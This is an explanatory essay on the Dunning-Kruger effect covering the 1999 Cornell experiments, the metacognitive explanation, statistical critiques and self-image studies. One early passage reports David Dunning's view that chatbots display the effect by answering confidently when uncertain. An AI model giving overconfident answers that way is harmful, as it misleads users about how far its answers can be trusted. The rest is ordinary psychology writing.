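# Proposed causes of the Dunning-Kruger effect in people, and whether they apply to machines

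## The 1999 experiments and the first explanation

The Dunning-Kruger effect is the pattern in which people who do badly on a test overestimate their results by more than anyone else who took it. David Dunning, a psychologist then at Cornell University, and his graduate student Justin Kruger measured it in *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999), which reported four studies in which undergraduates took tests of humour, logic or grammar and then judged their own results. Later studies, some by the same pair and their colleagues, found the same pattern among hunters taking a firearms quiz, laboratory technicians and medical students. Dunning recalls in Nautilus' *Why We Think We Know More Than We Do* (2026) that the name came from someone on the internet, who started writing about a "Dunning-Kruger syndrome" and then put up a Wikipedia page.

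Psychologists agree far more about the pattern than about its cause, and some use the name "Dunning-Kruger effect" for both. In *The Dunning-Kruger effect and its discontents*, Dunning (2022) first described the effect as a lack of the expertise needed to recognise one's own lack of expertise, which is a cause. He later argued that the effect is real whatever produces the misjudgments, which makes it a pattern. McIntosh and Della Sala (2022), in *Overconfident defenders of the Dunning-Kruger effect*, pointed out this shift and used the name only for the pattern. Their usage is more helpful because a reader can accept every number in the 1999 paper and still reject Kruger and Dunning's explanation. It also lets us ask whether machines show the pattern without assuming that they share its human cause. When Nautilus asked Dunning for a striking example of the effect today, he chose AI and said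 that chatbots show it because, with some exceptions, they do not hold back when they are uncertain. An explanation that fits students may not fit chatbots, which have no classmates to impress and no school history.

### How researchers measure it

In a study of the effect, participants take a test and then estimate either their raw score or their percentile before learning their results. A raw score is the number of answers they got right, such as 14 out of 20. A percentile is their rank among the people who took the same test, from 0 for the worst to about 100 for the best, with 50 as average. The researchers then sort participants by actual score into four roughly equal groups, called quartiles, and compare each group's average estimate with its average result.

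A student's estimate of her raw score depends only on how well she thinks she answered. Her estimate of her percentile also depends on how well she thinks her classmates did, so she can know exactly how many questions she got right and still misjudge her percentile if she is wrong about her classmates.

*The Dunning–Kruger Effect* (Dunning, 2011) gives a typical result from a college course. Just after a 45-point exam, 141 students estimated their score and their rank. Students in the bottom quartile were at the 12th percentile but believed they were near the 60th, and they overestimated their raw scores by nearly 30%. The class as a whole overestimated by only 3 points, with an average guess of 37 and an average score of 34. *Unskilled and unaware*, a 2024 study of 653 students, reports the same pattern. The bottom quartile averaged 46.8 on an exam and guessed 71.0.

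Some of this overestimation is arithmetic. A person who scores close to zero has almost no room to guess too low, so any error will tend to be an overestimate. Kruger and Dunning acknowledged this before presenting any data, and said the real question was how large the error would be.

### Four studies at Cornell

In the humour study, 65 undergraduates rated 30 jokes on a scale from 1 to 11. Kruger and Dunning had already collected ratings from eight professional comedians and dropped one whose ratings did not agree with the rest. Each student's score was the correlation between the student's ratings and those of the remaining seven comedians. The students then estimated, as a percentile, their own ability to recognise what is funny. The 16 students in the bottom quartile scored at the 12th percentile on average but placed themselves at the 58th.

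Humor is partly a matter of taste, so a student who disagreed with the seven comedians had not necessarily made a mistake. For the second study, Kruger and Dunning therefore gave 45 students 20 logic problems with definite answers, taken from a preparation guide for the American law school admission test. They also asked the students to estimate how many problems they had got right, because a high percentile estimate might come from a low opinion of one's classmates. The 11 students in the bottom quartile got 9.6 problems right on average but thought they had got 14.2, so a low opinion of classmates could not be the whole explanation.

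In the grammar study, 84 students read 20 sentences, each with a portion underlined, and chose either to keep the underlined words or to replace them with one of four rewordings. In the last study, 140 students solved ten versions of a puzzle known as the Wason selection task. A typical version shows four cards, A, 7, B and 4, and asks which ones you must turn over to test the rule that if a card has a vowel on one side, it must have an odd number on the other. The answer is A and 4, since an even number behind the A would break the rule, and so would a vowel behind the 4. You don't need to turn over the 7, because the rule allows any letter behind it. The 37 students in the bottom quartile solved 0.3 of the ten puzzles on average, and believed they had solved 5.5.

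The table gives group averages, with the actual figure first and the students' estimate second. Students in the humour study were not asked to estimate their raw scores. The ranks for that study refer to ability, while the other ranks refer to performance on the test.

| Study | Students | Bottom quartile, rank | Bottom quartile, right answers | Top quartile, rank | Top quartile, right answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
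| Humour | 65 | 12th; 58th | not asked | estimate too low | not asked |
| Logic | 45 | 12th; 62nd | 9.6; 14.2 of 20 | 86th; 68th | 16.9; 14.0 of 20 |
| Grammar | 84 | 10th; 61st | 9.2; 12.9 of 20 | 89th; 70th | 16.4; 16.9 of 20 |
| Wason puzzles | 140 | 13th; 53rd | 0.3; 5.5 of 10 | 90th; 79th | 10; just under 9 of 10 |

People usually say that the bottom quartile scored at the 12th percentile but placed themselves at the 62nd. Both figures are averages over the four studies. The 62 matches the average of the bottom quartiles' estimates of their general ability (58, 68, 67 and 55). Their estimates of their test performance were slightly lower.

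Students in the top quartile underestimated their percentile rank by 11 to 19 points, but their estimates of their raw scores were much closer to the truth. In the grammar study they guessed an average of 16.9 and scored 16.4, a difference too small to mean anything. In the Wason study they all had perfect scores, so any error had to be downward. They underestimated their raw scores by a sizeable amount only in the logic study, and the statistical evidence for that was borderline.

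A critic writing in Fortune (2023) objected that percentiles grossly exaggerate the error at the bottom. On the logic test, the bottom students had on average beaten about 12.5% of their classmates and believed they had beaten 62%, an error of 49.5 points. The same students overestimated their raw score by 4.6 questions out of 20, or 23 points on a 100-point scale. The objection is therefore fair for the logic test, and it is fair for the grammar test too. But on the Wason puzzles the raw-score error was 52 points and the percentile error was 40, so the choice of scale cannot explain the whole effect.

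### The metacognitive explanation

Kruger and Dunning proposed that people often need the same skill to do a task and to notice their mistakes at it. Psychologists call judgment about one's own thinking metacognition, and here it means telling which of your answers are right.

Grammar is the clearest example. Suppose the underlined words in a test sentence are "between you and I". One student knows that a preposition takes the object form and changes "I" to "me". Another has learned that "you and I" is always the educated form and leaves the phrase alone. When the researchers ask the second student how he did, he can only check his answer against the same mistaken rule, so it looks right to him. After twenty sentences, all his answers look reasonable to him, and he reports a high score. Because he doesn't know the correct rule, he gets the answer wrong and can't tell that he did. Kruger and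 Dunning called this a "dual burden".

Three further predictions follow. A student who doesn't know the rule should judge other people's grammar badly as well as his own. He should therefore learn little about his own ability from seeing better work. Teaching him the rule should improve his grammar and also let him see how badly he did before.

The top students need a different explanation, because they can check their answers well. Kruger and Dunning suggested that these students judge their own performance accurately but overestimate their classmates, assuming that most of them also found the questions easy. Psychologists call this the false-consensus effect. It would lower a strong student's percentile estimate without changing the raw-score estimate, which is roughly what the table shows.

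Kruger and Dunning expected the dual burden only where knowing about a thing and being good at it nearly coincide, as in grammar and logic. A basketball coach, by contrast, may understand the game thoroughly and be unable to dunk, and a bad golfer can see where the ball went. To overrate themselves, people also need enough knowledge to come up with an answer that looks plausible, so hardly anyone overrates their ability to translate Slovenian proverbs. McGill University's *The Dunning-Kruger Effect Is Probably Not Real* (2021) reports a related point from Dunning, that the effect has more to do with being misinformed than uninformed. You probably know that you don't know the boiling point of mercury, but if someone asks for the capital of Scotland, you may wrongly answer Glasgow with some confidence.

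Kruger and Dunning also acknowledged that their account could not explain why students in the other three quartiles overrated themselves too. Those students did so by an average of about 6 percentile points, compared with 50 for the bottom quartile. Both researchers accepted that other causes, such as the wish to think well of oneself, probably contributed.

### Two tests of the explanation

Kruger and Dunning ran two experiments to test whether poor insight caused the bad estimates. Four to six weeks after the grammar study, they invited back the 17 students in its bottom quartile and the 19 in its top quartile, and all of them came. Each student marked five classmates' tests. The five tests had the same average and spread as the whole class's, and the researchers told the students so. Top-quartile students marked fairly well, with an average correlation of .66 between their marks and the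 true scores, against .37 for the bottom quartile. Bottom-quartile students also made almost twice as much total error across the five tests (17.4 questions against 9.2).

The students then looked at their own tests again and re-rated themselves. Those in the top quartile raised their estimated rank on the test from about the 70th percentile to the 80th, close to the 89th they had earned. Their raw-score estimates did not change. The false-consensus account predicts this pattern, because they had learned about their classmates but learned nothing new about their own answers. Those in the bottom quartile raised their estimated rank from about the 61st percentile to the 65th, a change in the wrong direction but too small to distinguish from chance.

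This experiment is weaker evidence than it looks. People who do not know the rules of grammar will mark other people's grammar badly whatever the reason they overrate themselves, so the bad marking cannot show that a lack of insight causes their inflated self-estimates. It is more telling that seeing better answers did not correct the weak students' estimates.

In the Wason study, Kruger and Dunning also changed the students' skill. After all 140 had taken the test and estimated their results, half of them, chosen at random, got a short packet that taught how to solve such puzzles. The other half spent about ten minutes on an unrelated task. Everyone then reviewed their own test, said which answers they now thought were right, and estimated their results again.

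Among bottom-quartile students, the 19 who had read the packet correctly judged whether they were right or wrong on an average of 9.3 of their ten answers, and the 18 who had not read it did so on 3.5. The trained students lowered their estimate of how many puzzles they had solved from 5.3 to 1.0, and their estimated rank on the test fell from the 51st percentile to the 32nd. The untrained students raised their estimate of puzzles solved from 5.8 to 6.3 and did not change their estimated rank.

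Kruger and Dunning designed this study partly to answer a statistical objection. When two measures are imperfectly correlated, people who are extreme on one tend to be less extreme on the other. This tendency, called regression to the mean, guarantees that the lowest scorers will look somewhat overconfident. But the students' scores were already fixed when they opened the packet, so if the low scores alone had produced the overestimates, a lesson afterwards should not have changed their estimates.

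The lesson shows that the bottom students' estimates respond to knowledge of the task, but it is harder to say whether ignorance of the task had inflated those estimates. A packet that teaches the solution to ten puzzles of a single type works much like an answer key, and would presumably lower anyone's inflated estimate, including that of a student who had too high an opinion of her own logic to begin with. These students had also got nearly everything wrong, quite possibly through one misunderstanding repeated ten times, and that kind of failure is unusually easy to reveal all at once. The correction was only partial, because knowing that they had failed almost every puzzle did not tell the trained students how many classmates had done better. They estimated their raw scores about right but still put themselves at the 32nd percentile, when the bottom quartile as a whole stood at the 13th.

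The pair found further support in the untrained half of the class. Among students with the same test score, those who were worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones tended to overrate themselves more. Later attempts to confirm this link have had mixed results. Krueger and Mueller's *Unskilled, unaware, or both?* (2002) found no sign of it for any of the variables it tested, while Coutinho, O'Sullivan and Abuelenien's *The Dunning-Kruger Effect* (2026) found that low performers were confident in their right and wrong answers alike.

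### The popular misreading

People who did worse suspected that they had done worse, but their estimates fell much less steeply than their scores. On the grammar test, the bottom quartile put itself at the 61st percentile and the top quartile at the 70th. On the Wason puzzles, the figures were the 53rd and the 79th. In the college exam that Dunning describes, the weakest students rated themselves 15 to 20 percentile points lower than the strongest did. These data do not support the popular version of the effect, which claims that stupid people think they are cleverer than everyone else.

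The bottom quartile came closest to rating itself above the top quartile in the logic study, where it guessed 14.2 right answers and the top quartile guessed 14.0. Those guesses are effectively tied, and the bottom quartile still ranked itself lower than the top quartile ranked itself. The weakest students also did not think they were outstanding. In the Wason study, their estimates of their own standing were indistinguishable from average.

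The claim is also about particular skills. Kruger and Dunning wrote in a footnote that "incompetent" meant less competent than one's peers, as a matter of degree, and that they made no claim about how their low scorers would do in other domains. Their participants were all Cornell students, so the bottom quartile on the grammar test consisted of 17 people who knew less grammar than other Cornell students. The word "incompetent" made this easier to miss, as did the paper's opening anecdote about a man who robbed two banks with lemon juice on his face because he thought it made him invisible to cameras. McIntosh and Della Sala, who reject the dual-burden account, wrote that their main target was the popular meme and that they admire much of Dunning's research. Dunning dislikes the meme too. He told Nautilus that his biggest regret is that the name has become an insult, and that everyone has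 pockets of incompetence.

### Rival explanations

Four other explanations compete with the metacognitive one. Krueger and Mueller argued that regression to the mean, together with the better-than-average effect (most people's tendency to rate themselves above average), would produce the pattern even if weak performers were no worse than others at judging themselves. Chris Dawson of the University of Bath and a colleague have since argued that better statistics reverse the pattern. Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021), in *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence*, showed that the beliefs people hold about their ability before seeing any questions could generate the pattern with or without poor insight. A third explanation is that if many weak performers have nearly the same ability, they will find it hard to judge where they rank among one another.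 Economists have suspected that participants have no reason to judge themselves carefully, or would rather look good, and Ehrlinger, Johnson and colleagues (2008) tested this in *Why the unskilled are unaware*.

Any of these explanations has to account for why the lowest scorers in the 1999 studies overestimated themselves by around 50 percentile points, while the top quartile underestimated themselves by much less. It also has to work both for people's estimates of how they compare with others and for their estimates of their absolute scores. *Skill and self-knowledge* (2022), a replication, found that overestimation shrank as skill rose for both, with a correlation of −.57 for relative estimates and −.43 for absolute ones. An explanation based only on rank would leave out the students who solved almost none of the Wason puzzles but thought they had solved more than half.

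## How much of the pattern comes from measurement and averaging

Krueger and Mueller accepted the 1999 numbers but disputed their cause. (Joachim Krueger is a different person from Justin Kruger.) Their paper, *Unskilled, unaware, or both?*, attributes the pattern to the better-than-average effect and regression to the mean. The better-than-average effect is well documented. In one survey, 94% of college professors said their work was above average, and in another, 42% of the engineers at one company put their own work in the top 5%. Regression to the mean arises because people's estimates follow their actual results only loosely, so a student who does much better than a classmate will rate herself only a little higher.

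### The arithmetic

Suppose the students in a class place themselves at the 66th percentile on average, and each extra point of actual rank adds only 0.3 points to a student's estimate. Then:

estimated rank = 66 + 0.3 × (actual rank − 50)

The bottom quarter of the class has an average rank of 12.5, which is 37.5 points below the middle, so its average guess is 66 minus about 11, or 55. The top quarter has an average rank of 87.5 and guesses 77. The bottom quarter guesses about 42 points too high and the top quarter about 10 too low. On Kruger and Dunning's Wason puzzles, the bottom quarter guessed 40 points too high and the top quarter 11 too low.

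The same line applies to every student in this imaginary class, so none of them has a special deficit. The table shows the effect of changing the average estimate or the slope.

| Average estimate | Rise per point of actual rank | Bottom quarter guesses | Error | Top quarter guesses | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 66 | 0.3 | 55 | +42 | 77 | −10 |
| 50 | 0.3 | 39 | +26 | 61 | −26 |
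| 34 | 0.3 | 23 | +10 | 45 | −42 |
| 50 | 0 | 50 | +37.5 | 50 | −37.5 |

If students rate themselves as average overall, the errors at the two ends are the same size. If the slope were 1 and the average estimate stayed at 66, everyone would overestimate by 16 points until the estimates reached the top of the scale. Krueger and Mueller also found in their own data that the errors were no longer lopsided when they statistically removed either the better-than-average effect or the regression. Strong performers did worse than weak ones in one respect, because they were more likely to ignore their own estimates of how others had done when judging their standing in the group.

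This is a good argument against inferring the dual burden from the famous graph of four quartiles alone, since the graph looks much the same with or without a special deficit at the bottom. It doesn't show that there is no such deficit, or explain why the slope is so low. On the 1999 grammar test, the slope was about 0.1, lower than in the example, because actual rank rose by 79 points from the bottom quartile to the top while estimates rose by 9.

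### Bad luck on the exam

Part of Krueger and Mueller's answer was that tests measure skill imperfectly. A student who usually gets about 28 out of 40 might get 23 on an exam that concentrates on the chapters she skimmed. If she guesses that she got 28, a researcher who sorts the class by this exam will put her in a low group and count her as 5 points overconfident, although she is right about her general ability. Another student with the same ability and the same guess will count as underconfident if she gets easier questions and scores 33. McIntosh and Della Sala call this double-dipping, because the researcher uses one score both to sort people by ability and to judge their estimates.

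If this kind of luck causes most of the misjudgment, correcting for it should remove most of the misjudgment. Krueger and Mueller made the correction in two datasets, and much of the error among both low and high scorers disappeared. Ehrlinger and colleagues, including Dunning and Kruger, then tried the correction outside the laboratory.

In their Study 1, 124 students in a large psychology course estimated their raw score and percentile at the end of an exam marked out of 40. Five weeks later the class sat a second exam, and the researchers used the agreement between the two exams to measure reliability. Reliability was low, with raw scores correlating at .50 and ranks at .52.

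The correction itself is one line:

corrected slope = observed slope ÷ reliability

A regression line always passes through the point that represents both averages, so the correction rotates the line around that point and makes it steeper. The correction reduced the bottom quartile's overestimate of its score from 8.4 points out of 40 to 7.2. It reduced the overestimate of percentile rank only from 49 points to about 44.

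The class averages show why the exam's low reliability made so little difference. Students scored 28.5 on average and guessed 32.0. From the bottom quartile to the top, scores rose by 12.6 points (22.2 to 34.8) while guesses rose by 2.5 (30.4 to 32.9), a slope of about 0.2. Dividing the slope by the exam's reliability of .50 doubles it to 0.4. For a score of 22.2, the original line gives a guess of 30.7 and the corrected line gives 29.5, so the overestimate falls from 8.5 to 7.3, which matches the published figures apart from rounding.

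Of those 8.5 points, 3.5 come from the class's overall overestimate, which a correction for reliability doesn't change because it rotates the line around the averages. The other 5 come from the flatness of the line, and the correction removes about 1.3 of them. Removing all 5 would require a corrected slope of 1, and so a reliability as low as the observed slope, about 0.2, at which exam scores would be mostly chance. At the top of the class, the overall overestimate and the flat slope have opposite effects, and the correction removed nearly the whole error, reducing the underestimate from 1.7 points to 0.2.

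The figure of 7.2 can be criticized from both sides. It describes a student whose real ability corresponds to a score of 22.2, and the bottom quartile was probably not that weak. With a reliability of .50, half of the quartile's distance from the class average was luck, so the same students should average about 25.4 on an equivalent exam, compared with the 30.4 they had guessed. For these students, luck accounts for around 3 of the 8 points by which they seemed to overrate their ability.

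On the other hand, the researchers asked students how they did on the exam they were about to hand in. A student who thinks she scored 30 points but scored 22 is wrong about that exam, whatever her usual marks are. Bad luck with the questions may help explain her low score, but she still didn't notice she was getting them wrong. The reliability estimate is probably also too low, since some students will have studied harder for the second exam, and a low estimate makes the correction too large.

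Study 2 took place at a debate tournament at Cornell, where teams go through six preliminary rounds without hearing any results. After each round the debaters guessed whether they had won, how they ranked among the four speakers, and what score the judge had given them. Of the 108 debaters, 58 answered for at least three rounds. Those in the bottom quartile thought they had won 59% of their matches but actually won 22%.

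Judges' scores were much more consistent than the exam marks, with a reliability of .85, so there was little to correct. The correction reduced the bottom quartile's overestimate of the judge's score from 2.0 points to 1.9, on a scale that in practice ran from 22 to 27. (Those figures come from the fitted line. The group's average guess was only about 1.1 points above its average score.) The researchers could not correct the win rates, because tournaments pair winners with winners, which makes the number of wins a poor measure of skill. So the more dramatic finding, that the bottom quartile put its win rate at 59% when it was 22%, is less secure. Even the top quartile overestimated its win rate, guessing 95% when it was 77%.

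Feld, Sauermann and de Grip (2017), in *Estimating the Relationship between Skill and Overconfidence*, used a cleaner method to deal with double-dipping, where the same exam grade measures both skill and overconfidence. Overconfidence is a student's guess minus her grade, so a bad day lowers her grade and raises her measured overconfidence, and an ordinary regression counts her bad luck as evidence for the effect. The economists used students' grade point averages as an instrument, so they relied only on the part of the exam grade that the average could predict. Luck on one exam day is unrelated to grades in other courses, so it drops out of the estimate.

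The less skilled economics students were still more overconfident than the skilled ones, but the relationship was significantly weaker than ordinary regression suggested. Dunning cites this as proof that the effect survives, McIntosh and Della Sala cite it as proof that double-dipping inflates the effect, and both are right. Measurement error causes a small part of the pattern, at least on tests as reliable as a normal university exam.

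### Hard tests and easy tests

Burson, Larrick and Klayman (2006), in *Skilled or unskilled, but still unaware of it*, challenged the better-than-average part of the argument. Justin Kruger had shown in 1999 that people tend to rate themselves above average on easy tasks and below average on hard ones, because they notice their own difficulty with a hard task but overlook that others find it hard too. Burson and colleagues reasoned that if people at every skill level are equally bad at judging how they rank, the difficulty of the test will determine whose self-ratings look least accurate.

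Their prediction follows from the table above. If the slope stays at 0.3 but a hard test lowers the average estimate to the 34th percentile, the bottom quarter guesses 23 and overestimates itself by only 10 points, while the top quarter guesses 45 and underestimates itself by 42. The errors change even though nobody has gained or lost any insight.

Three studies used trivia questions and a word-finding game, in versions made to seem either easy or hard. People's estimates of their rank tended to depend little on how well they performed and a great deal on which version they took. On easy versions, the weakest performers were grossly overconfident. On hard versions, they looked accurate, and the best performers badly underrated themselves.

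Ehrlinger and colleagues replied that the 1999 tests were not easy. Average scores ranged from 49% on the Wason puzzles to 66% on the grammar test, and the weakest students still thought they were above average. This reply is weaker than it sounds, because the claim was about how hard a test *seems*, and the Wason puzzles are hard but don't seem so. Students in the bottom quartile thought the average student had got 63% of them right, and students in the top quartile thought 74%, when the true figure was 49%.

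But this supports the metacognitive explanation as much as it weakens it. If people who fail a test find it easy, an obvious possible reason is that they don't know the rule that makes their answers wrong.

Dunning's other reply is that trivia questions often fail his condition that people must know enough to come up with a plausible answer. Participants in the Burson studies rated themselves below average on every task, which is unusual in this literature. I think his description of trivia is fair, but his reply is also a substantial concession, because it means that the pattern in percentile estimates depends on the kind of test and can reverse.

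Test difficulty affects people's estimates of their raw scores differently from their estimates of their rank. Moore and Healy found that on difficult tasks people overestimate their own scores but believe they did worse than others, and that on easy tasks both errors reverse. So a hard test that makes the weakest students look realistic about their rank will not make them realistic about how many answers they got right. Ehrlinger and colleagues made the same point with their own data, in which the bottom quartile overestimated its raw score on each test as well as its rank.

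They also tried to work out where the errors in rank came from. They pooled the three 1999 studies that had raw-score estimates with their own exam study, and calculated how much weight people gave to their own estimated score and to the score they imagined for the average student. Then they replaced each estimate in turn with the true score. If the bottom quartile had known its own raw scores, it would have placed its performance at the 28th percentile instead of the 58th. If it had known the class average instead, it would have moved further from the truth, to the 63rd, because these students had also overestimated their classmates. If the top quartile had known either one, its estimate would have risen from the 74th percentile to about the 80th.

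That is decent evidence that the weakest students misjudge their rank mainly because they misjudge their own answers, but it doesn't show that a lack of skill made them misjudge those answers. Regression would push the lowest scorers' raw-score guesses too high as well, and the calculation uses those guesses but doesn't account for what produced them.

### Random numbers

Some critics have reproduced Kruger and Dunning's graph with simulated data. Ackerman, Beier and Bowen (2002) simulated two variables with a correlation of only .19, labelled them knowledge and self-reported knowledge, and got a similar graph. In *Random Number Simulations Reveal How Random Noise Affects the Measurements*, Nuhfer, Cogan and colleagues (2016) took paired measures of actual and self-assessed science literacy from 1,154 participants and modelled the dataset with random numbers. Patrick McKnight, a psychologist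 at George Mason University who had been teaching the effect to his students, repeated the simulation in different software for McGill's article and stopped believing in the effect.

The blog Economics from the Top Down (2022) explains that if you plot people's error against their score, the score is on both sides of the comparison, because the error is the estimate minus the score. Even if the scores and estimates are unrelated random numbers with the same spread, the correlation between score and error will be about −.71.

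McGill's article concludes that a real psychological effect could not come out of random noise, and compares it with a human bias towards calling heads in coin tosses, which would stand out against a computer's random calls. I think this is a mistake. Random calls are the right benchmark for a coin because an unbiased caller would make them, but an unbiased judge of her own test would estimate her actual score rather than guess at random. A simulation in which estimates have nothing to do with performance therefore represents people with no insight at all, and it would be a remarkable finding if students really behaved like that.

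The graph alone can't show that only weak performers have a deficit, because everyone in the random-number simulation is equally clueless and the graph still appears to single out the people at the bottom. But random guesses match the real data less closely than the pictures suggest. Random guesses average 50 in every quartile (the last row of the table), whereas real students in the lowest quartile put themselves near 60, and real estimates rise with performance. In the college exam that Dunning describes, estimates correlated with results at .47 for percentiles and .60 for raw scores.

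Nuhfer's group also counted individuals instead of averaging them. Nuhfer told McGill that only about 5 or 6% of people in the data were "unskilled and unaware", and that novices and experts overestimate and underestimate themselves equally often, though experts' errors span a narrower range. A member of the group wrote on Social Science Space that nearly 80% of unskilled students estimated their ability fairly well and 3.9% significantly underestimated it, leaving about one in six who significantly overestimated it.

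Dunning objects that the group collected fine-grained estimates and then sorted people into crude bins, such as more or less than 20 points overconfident. The 80% figure depends on where the researchers drew that line, so it is hard to compare with the averages in other studies. It still helps correct the idea that most unskilled people wildly misjudge themselves.

### The ends of the scale

Magnus and Peresetsky (2022), in *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect*, proposed a different artefact, which comes from the limits of the grading scale. Students who score near zero have little room to guess too low, as Kruger and Dunning had acknowledged, and a student who scores 95 out of 100 can hardly guess too high. Magnus and Peresetsky tested this explanation on 665 economics students in Moscow, who predicted their statistics grade halfway through the exam and earned a bonus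 point if they came within 3 points. The average grade was 39.8 and the average prediction was 38.6, so the class was not overconfident on average.

In their model, each student's guess equals the actual grade plus random error, with guesses kept within the grading scale. No student has better insight than any other. They report a near-perfect fit and conclude that the effect is a statistical artefact that needs no psychological explanation.

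The conclusion depends on how large the random error is. Maximum likelihood estimation, which picks the value that makes all the individual predictions most probable, gave a standard deviation of about 12.7 points. That is close to the standard deviation of the measured differences between predictions and grades, which was 13.0. With errors of that size, the ends of the scale have little effect. In the simplest version of the model, a floor at zero raises the average guess of a student who scored 20 by about 0.3 points.

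The near-perfect fit came from a second method, which matched the model's average curve to the curve in the data and needed a standard deviation of 29.6. A standard deviation that large would raise the same student's average guess by about 4.4 points, but the students' guesses were much less scattered than that. The curve fits only if one ignores how far individual students' guesses were from their grades, so the paper does not show that the ends of the scale produced the pattern in this class.

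The ends of the scale must matter more on tests like the Wason puzzles, where the bottom quartile solved almost none. Even there, a floor on scores does not explain why these students guessed 5.5 out of 10 when they could have guessed 1.

### Looking for a bend in the line

Gignac and Zajenkowski (2020), in *The Dunning-Kruger effect is (mostly) a statistical artefact*, proposed two tests that might separate a special deficit from general inaccuracy if the quartile graph cannot. Ordinary regression produces a straight line with an even scatter around it. If low performers have unusually poor insight, their estimates should scatter more widely around the line than other people's, which the Glejser test can detect. The line might also flatten out at the bottom, which would show up in a regression with a squared term. Using these tests on a sample of the general public, Gignac and Zajenkowski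 found much less evidence for the effect than Kruger and Dunning had found with their own methods.

Hiller, a critic, later recommended asking people to rate their intelligence as a percentile. *Still no Dunning-Kruger effect* (2023) replied that one study had already done so, and that its results largely failed to support the Dunning-Kruger hypothesis under the non-linear regression test.

These tests are a real improvement on the quartile graph, but I would not rely heavily on the scatter test. Kruger and Dunning's student who is sure that "between you and I" is correct makes a predictable error rather than a random guess, and so does everyone else who learned the same false rule. Such a group could overestimate its scores by a wide margin with very little scatter, and the Glejser test would not detect it. Looking for the bend is better, but a slight bend is hard to detect without a very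 large sample.

### Does "regression" only rename the problem?

Dunning's most general answer is that calling the pattern a regression effect renames it without explaining it. No two variables correlate perfectly, so the estimates will regress, but he wants to know why performance and perceived performance are so weakly correlated.

He is right about this, and his critics mostly agree. McIntosh and Della Sala compare the matter to height and weight. You can measure both almost without error, but the tallest people are still, on average, less extreme in weight than in height, because the two are imperfectly related. In the same way, they write, the loose relation between ability and self-estimates doesn't show why the two are loosely related. The blog Replication Index criticizes psychologists for confusing regression with unreliable measurement. The confusion matters here because Ehrlinger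 and colleagues showed that unreliable exams cause little of the flat slope, which leaves the rest of the regression unexplained.

The objection does not support the dual-burden explanation. Anything that weakens the link between skill and self-estimate for everybody can flatten the slope, and several such causes do not involve a lack of insight among the least skilled. People may avoid the ends of the scale. Magnus and Peresetsky note that no student predicts 0 or 100, however weak or brilliant, and that a slope can be below 1 even when the correlation is perfect. A class in which everyone knew the exact order of merit, but nobody would claim a rank below 55 or above 77, would produce the pattern in the worked example. People may also reasonably rely on what they already believed about themselves, which narrows the range of estimates in the same way.

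Regression also cannot raise a group's average. Dunning cites an assessment in which 95 medical students performed CPR. An examiner failed 36 of them, but only three thought they had failed. Regression can't explain that gap, so the students were overconfident as a group, which needs some kind of psychological explanation. That explanation need not be the dual burden, and a pass/fail test can't show whether it is, because the students who passed had no way to overrate themselves.

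Dunning's better example comes from work on financial questions. Asked what £100 becomes after 20 years at 5% compound interest, some people assume that money grows in a straight line and answer £200. The right answer is £265. People with this wrong theory are confident, while people with no theory are more aware that they don't know. Dunning and his colleagues found that the effect is most pronounced where people hold such systematic misconceptions, and he argues that misconceptions would make no difference if the effect were purely statistical. I think the misconception and statistical accounts are compatible here. A wrong rule lowers someone's score without lowering her confidence, which weakens the correlation between score and confidence across the whole group, and the weaker correlation produces the regression. McIntosh and Della Sala accept that some cases of overconfidence have this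 cause.

A direct test would compare how well weak and strong performers judge their own answers. A reliability correction can't do that because it fits a single slope to the whole class. McIntosh and Della Sala expect that good methods would often show the poorest performers to be the least able to tell their successes from their failures, but they add that this would not make those people overconfident. Someone who cannot tell which of her answers are right could still correctly estimate that she got about a third of them right.

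## One test under two names: self-image as a source of score estimates

A student who can't tell which of her answers are right still has to give a number when a researcher asks how many she got right. She can base it on the opinion she already had of herself. If she thinks she is good at logic, she will probably guess that she did well on a logic test.

Joyce Ehrlinger and David Dunning tested this idea in studies published in 2003. In the simplest one, participants took a logical reasoning test and then estimated their raw score and their percentile. Their raw-score estimates correlated as strongly with their existing opinion of their logical ability as with the number of questions they got right. Their percentile estimates correlated more strongly with that opinion than with their actual score.

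A correlation like this doesn't show that the opinion produced the estimate. Some people rate themselves highly whenever asked, perhaps because they like to think well of themselves, and they would do so before and after the test. To find out whether the opinion affects the estimate, researchers have to change the opinion and keep everything else the same.

### The relabelled test

Ehrlinger and Dunning wrote a ten-question test based on analytical items from the GRE, an American admission test for graduate school. They told some participants that it measured abstract reasoning, which these participants said they were good at. They told others that it measured computer programming skill, which these participants said they lacked. Both groups got the same scores, but those who thought the test measured abstract reasoning believed they had answered about one more question correctly and ranked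 themselves 12 percentile points higher.

Only the test's label differed between the groups, so the difference in their estimates must come from something the label brought to mind. The questions and the scores were the same, so neither the difficulty of the test nor the skill of the participants can explain it. Regression to the mean and a general tendency to rate oneself above average can't explain it either, because they would affect both groups equally.

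It is less certain that this something was an opinion about oneself. "Computer programming" also sounds difficult, and a participant might guess low because she expects everybody to do badly. In principle, that should lower her raw-score estimate but not her percentile estimate. However, Burson and colleagues found that tests that seem hard also lower people's estimates of their rank, so the drop in percentile estimates doesn't rule out this explanation.

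Another of the 2003 studies avoids this problem by keeping the description of the test constant. Before a quiz on North American geography, the researchers asked some participants whether they had ever visited places such as Wyoming or Nebraska, and asked others about places such as New York City or California. Those asked about Wyoming and Nebraska rated their performance on the quiz lower than the other group did, regardless of their actual results. A suspicious participant might have taken the questions as a hint that the quiz would be obscure, but the most natural reading is that the questions made people doubt how much geography they knew.

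Ehrlinger and Dunning also studied a difference in self-image that already existed. They gave male and female college students a test on scientific concepts, on which the two groups did equally well. The women's estimates of how many questions they had got right were 13% lower than the men's, and they ranked themselves 17 percentile points lower. In the statistical analysis, the students' earlier beliefs about their scientific talent accounted for both differences. At the end of the session, the researchers asked the students whether they would like to enter a science quiz show, and 70% of the men expressed some interest, compared with 49% of the women. This gap was linked to the students' impressions of how they had done rather than to their scores. The researchers did not assign these beliefs at random, so the study is weaker evidence about causes than the relabelled test. It does show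 that the same process can keep competent people from recognizing their competence.

### Why taking the test doesn't correct the belief

People taking a test learn a good deal about how it is going from how quickly they can answer each question and whether they recognise the topic. They are more confident in answers that come quickly and in topics that feel familiar, and usually they are right to be. These signals can mislead, though. For example, showing people the sum 45 + 56 makes them more confident that they can work out 45 × 56. Still, one would expect this experience to outweigh a vague opinion of their own ability formed years earlier.

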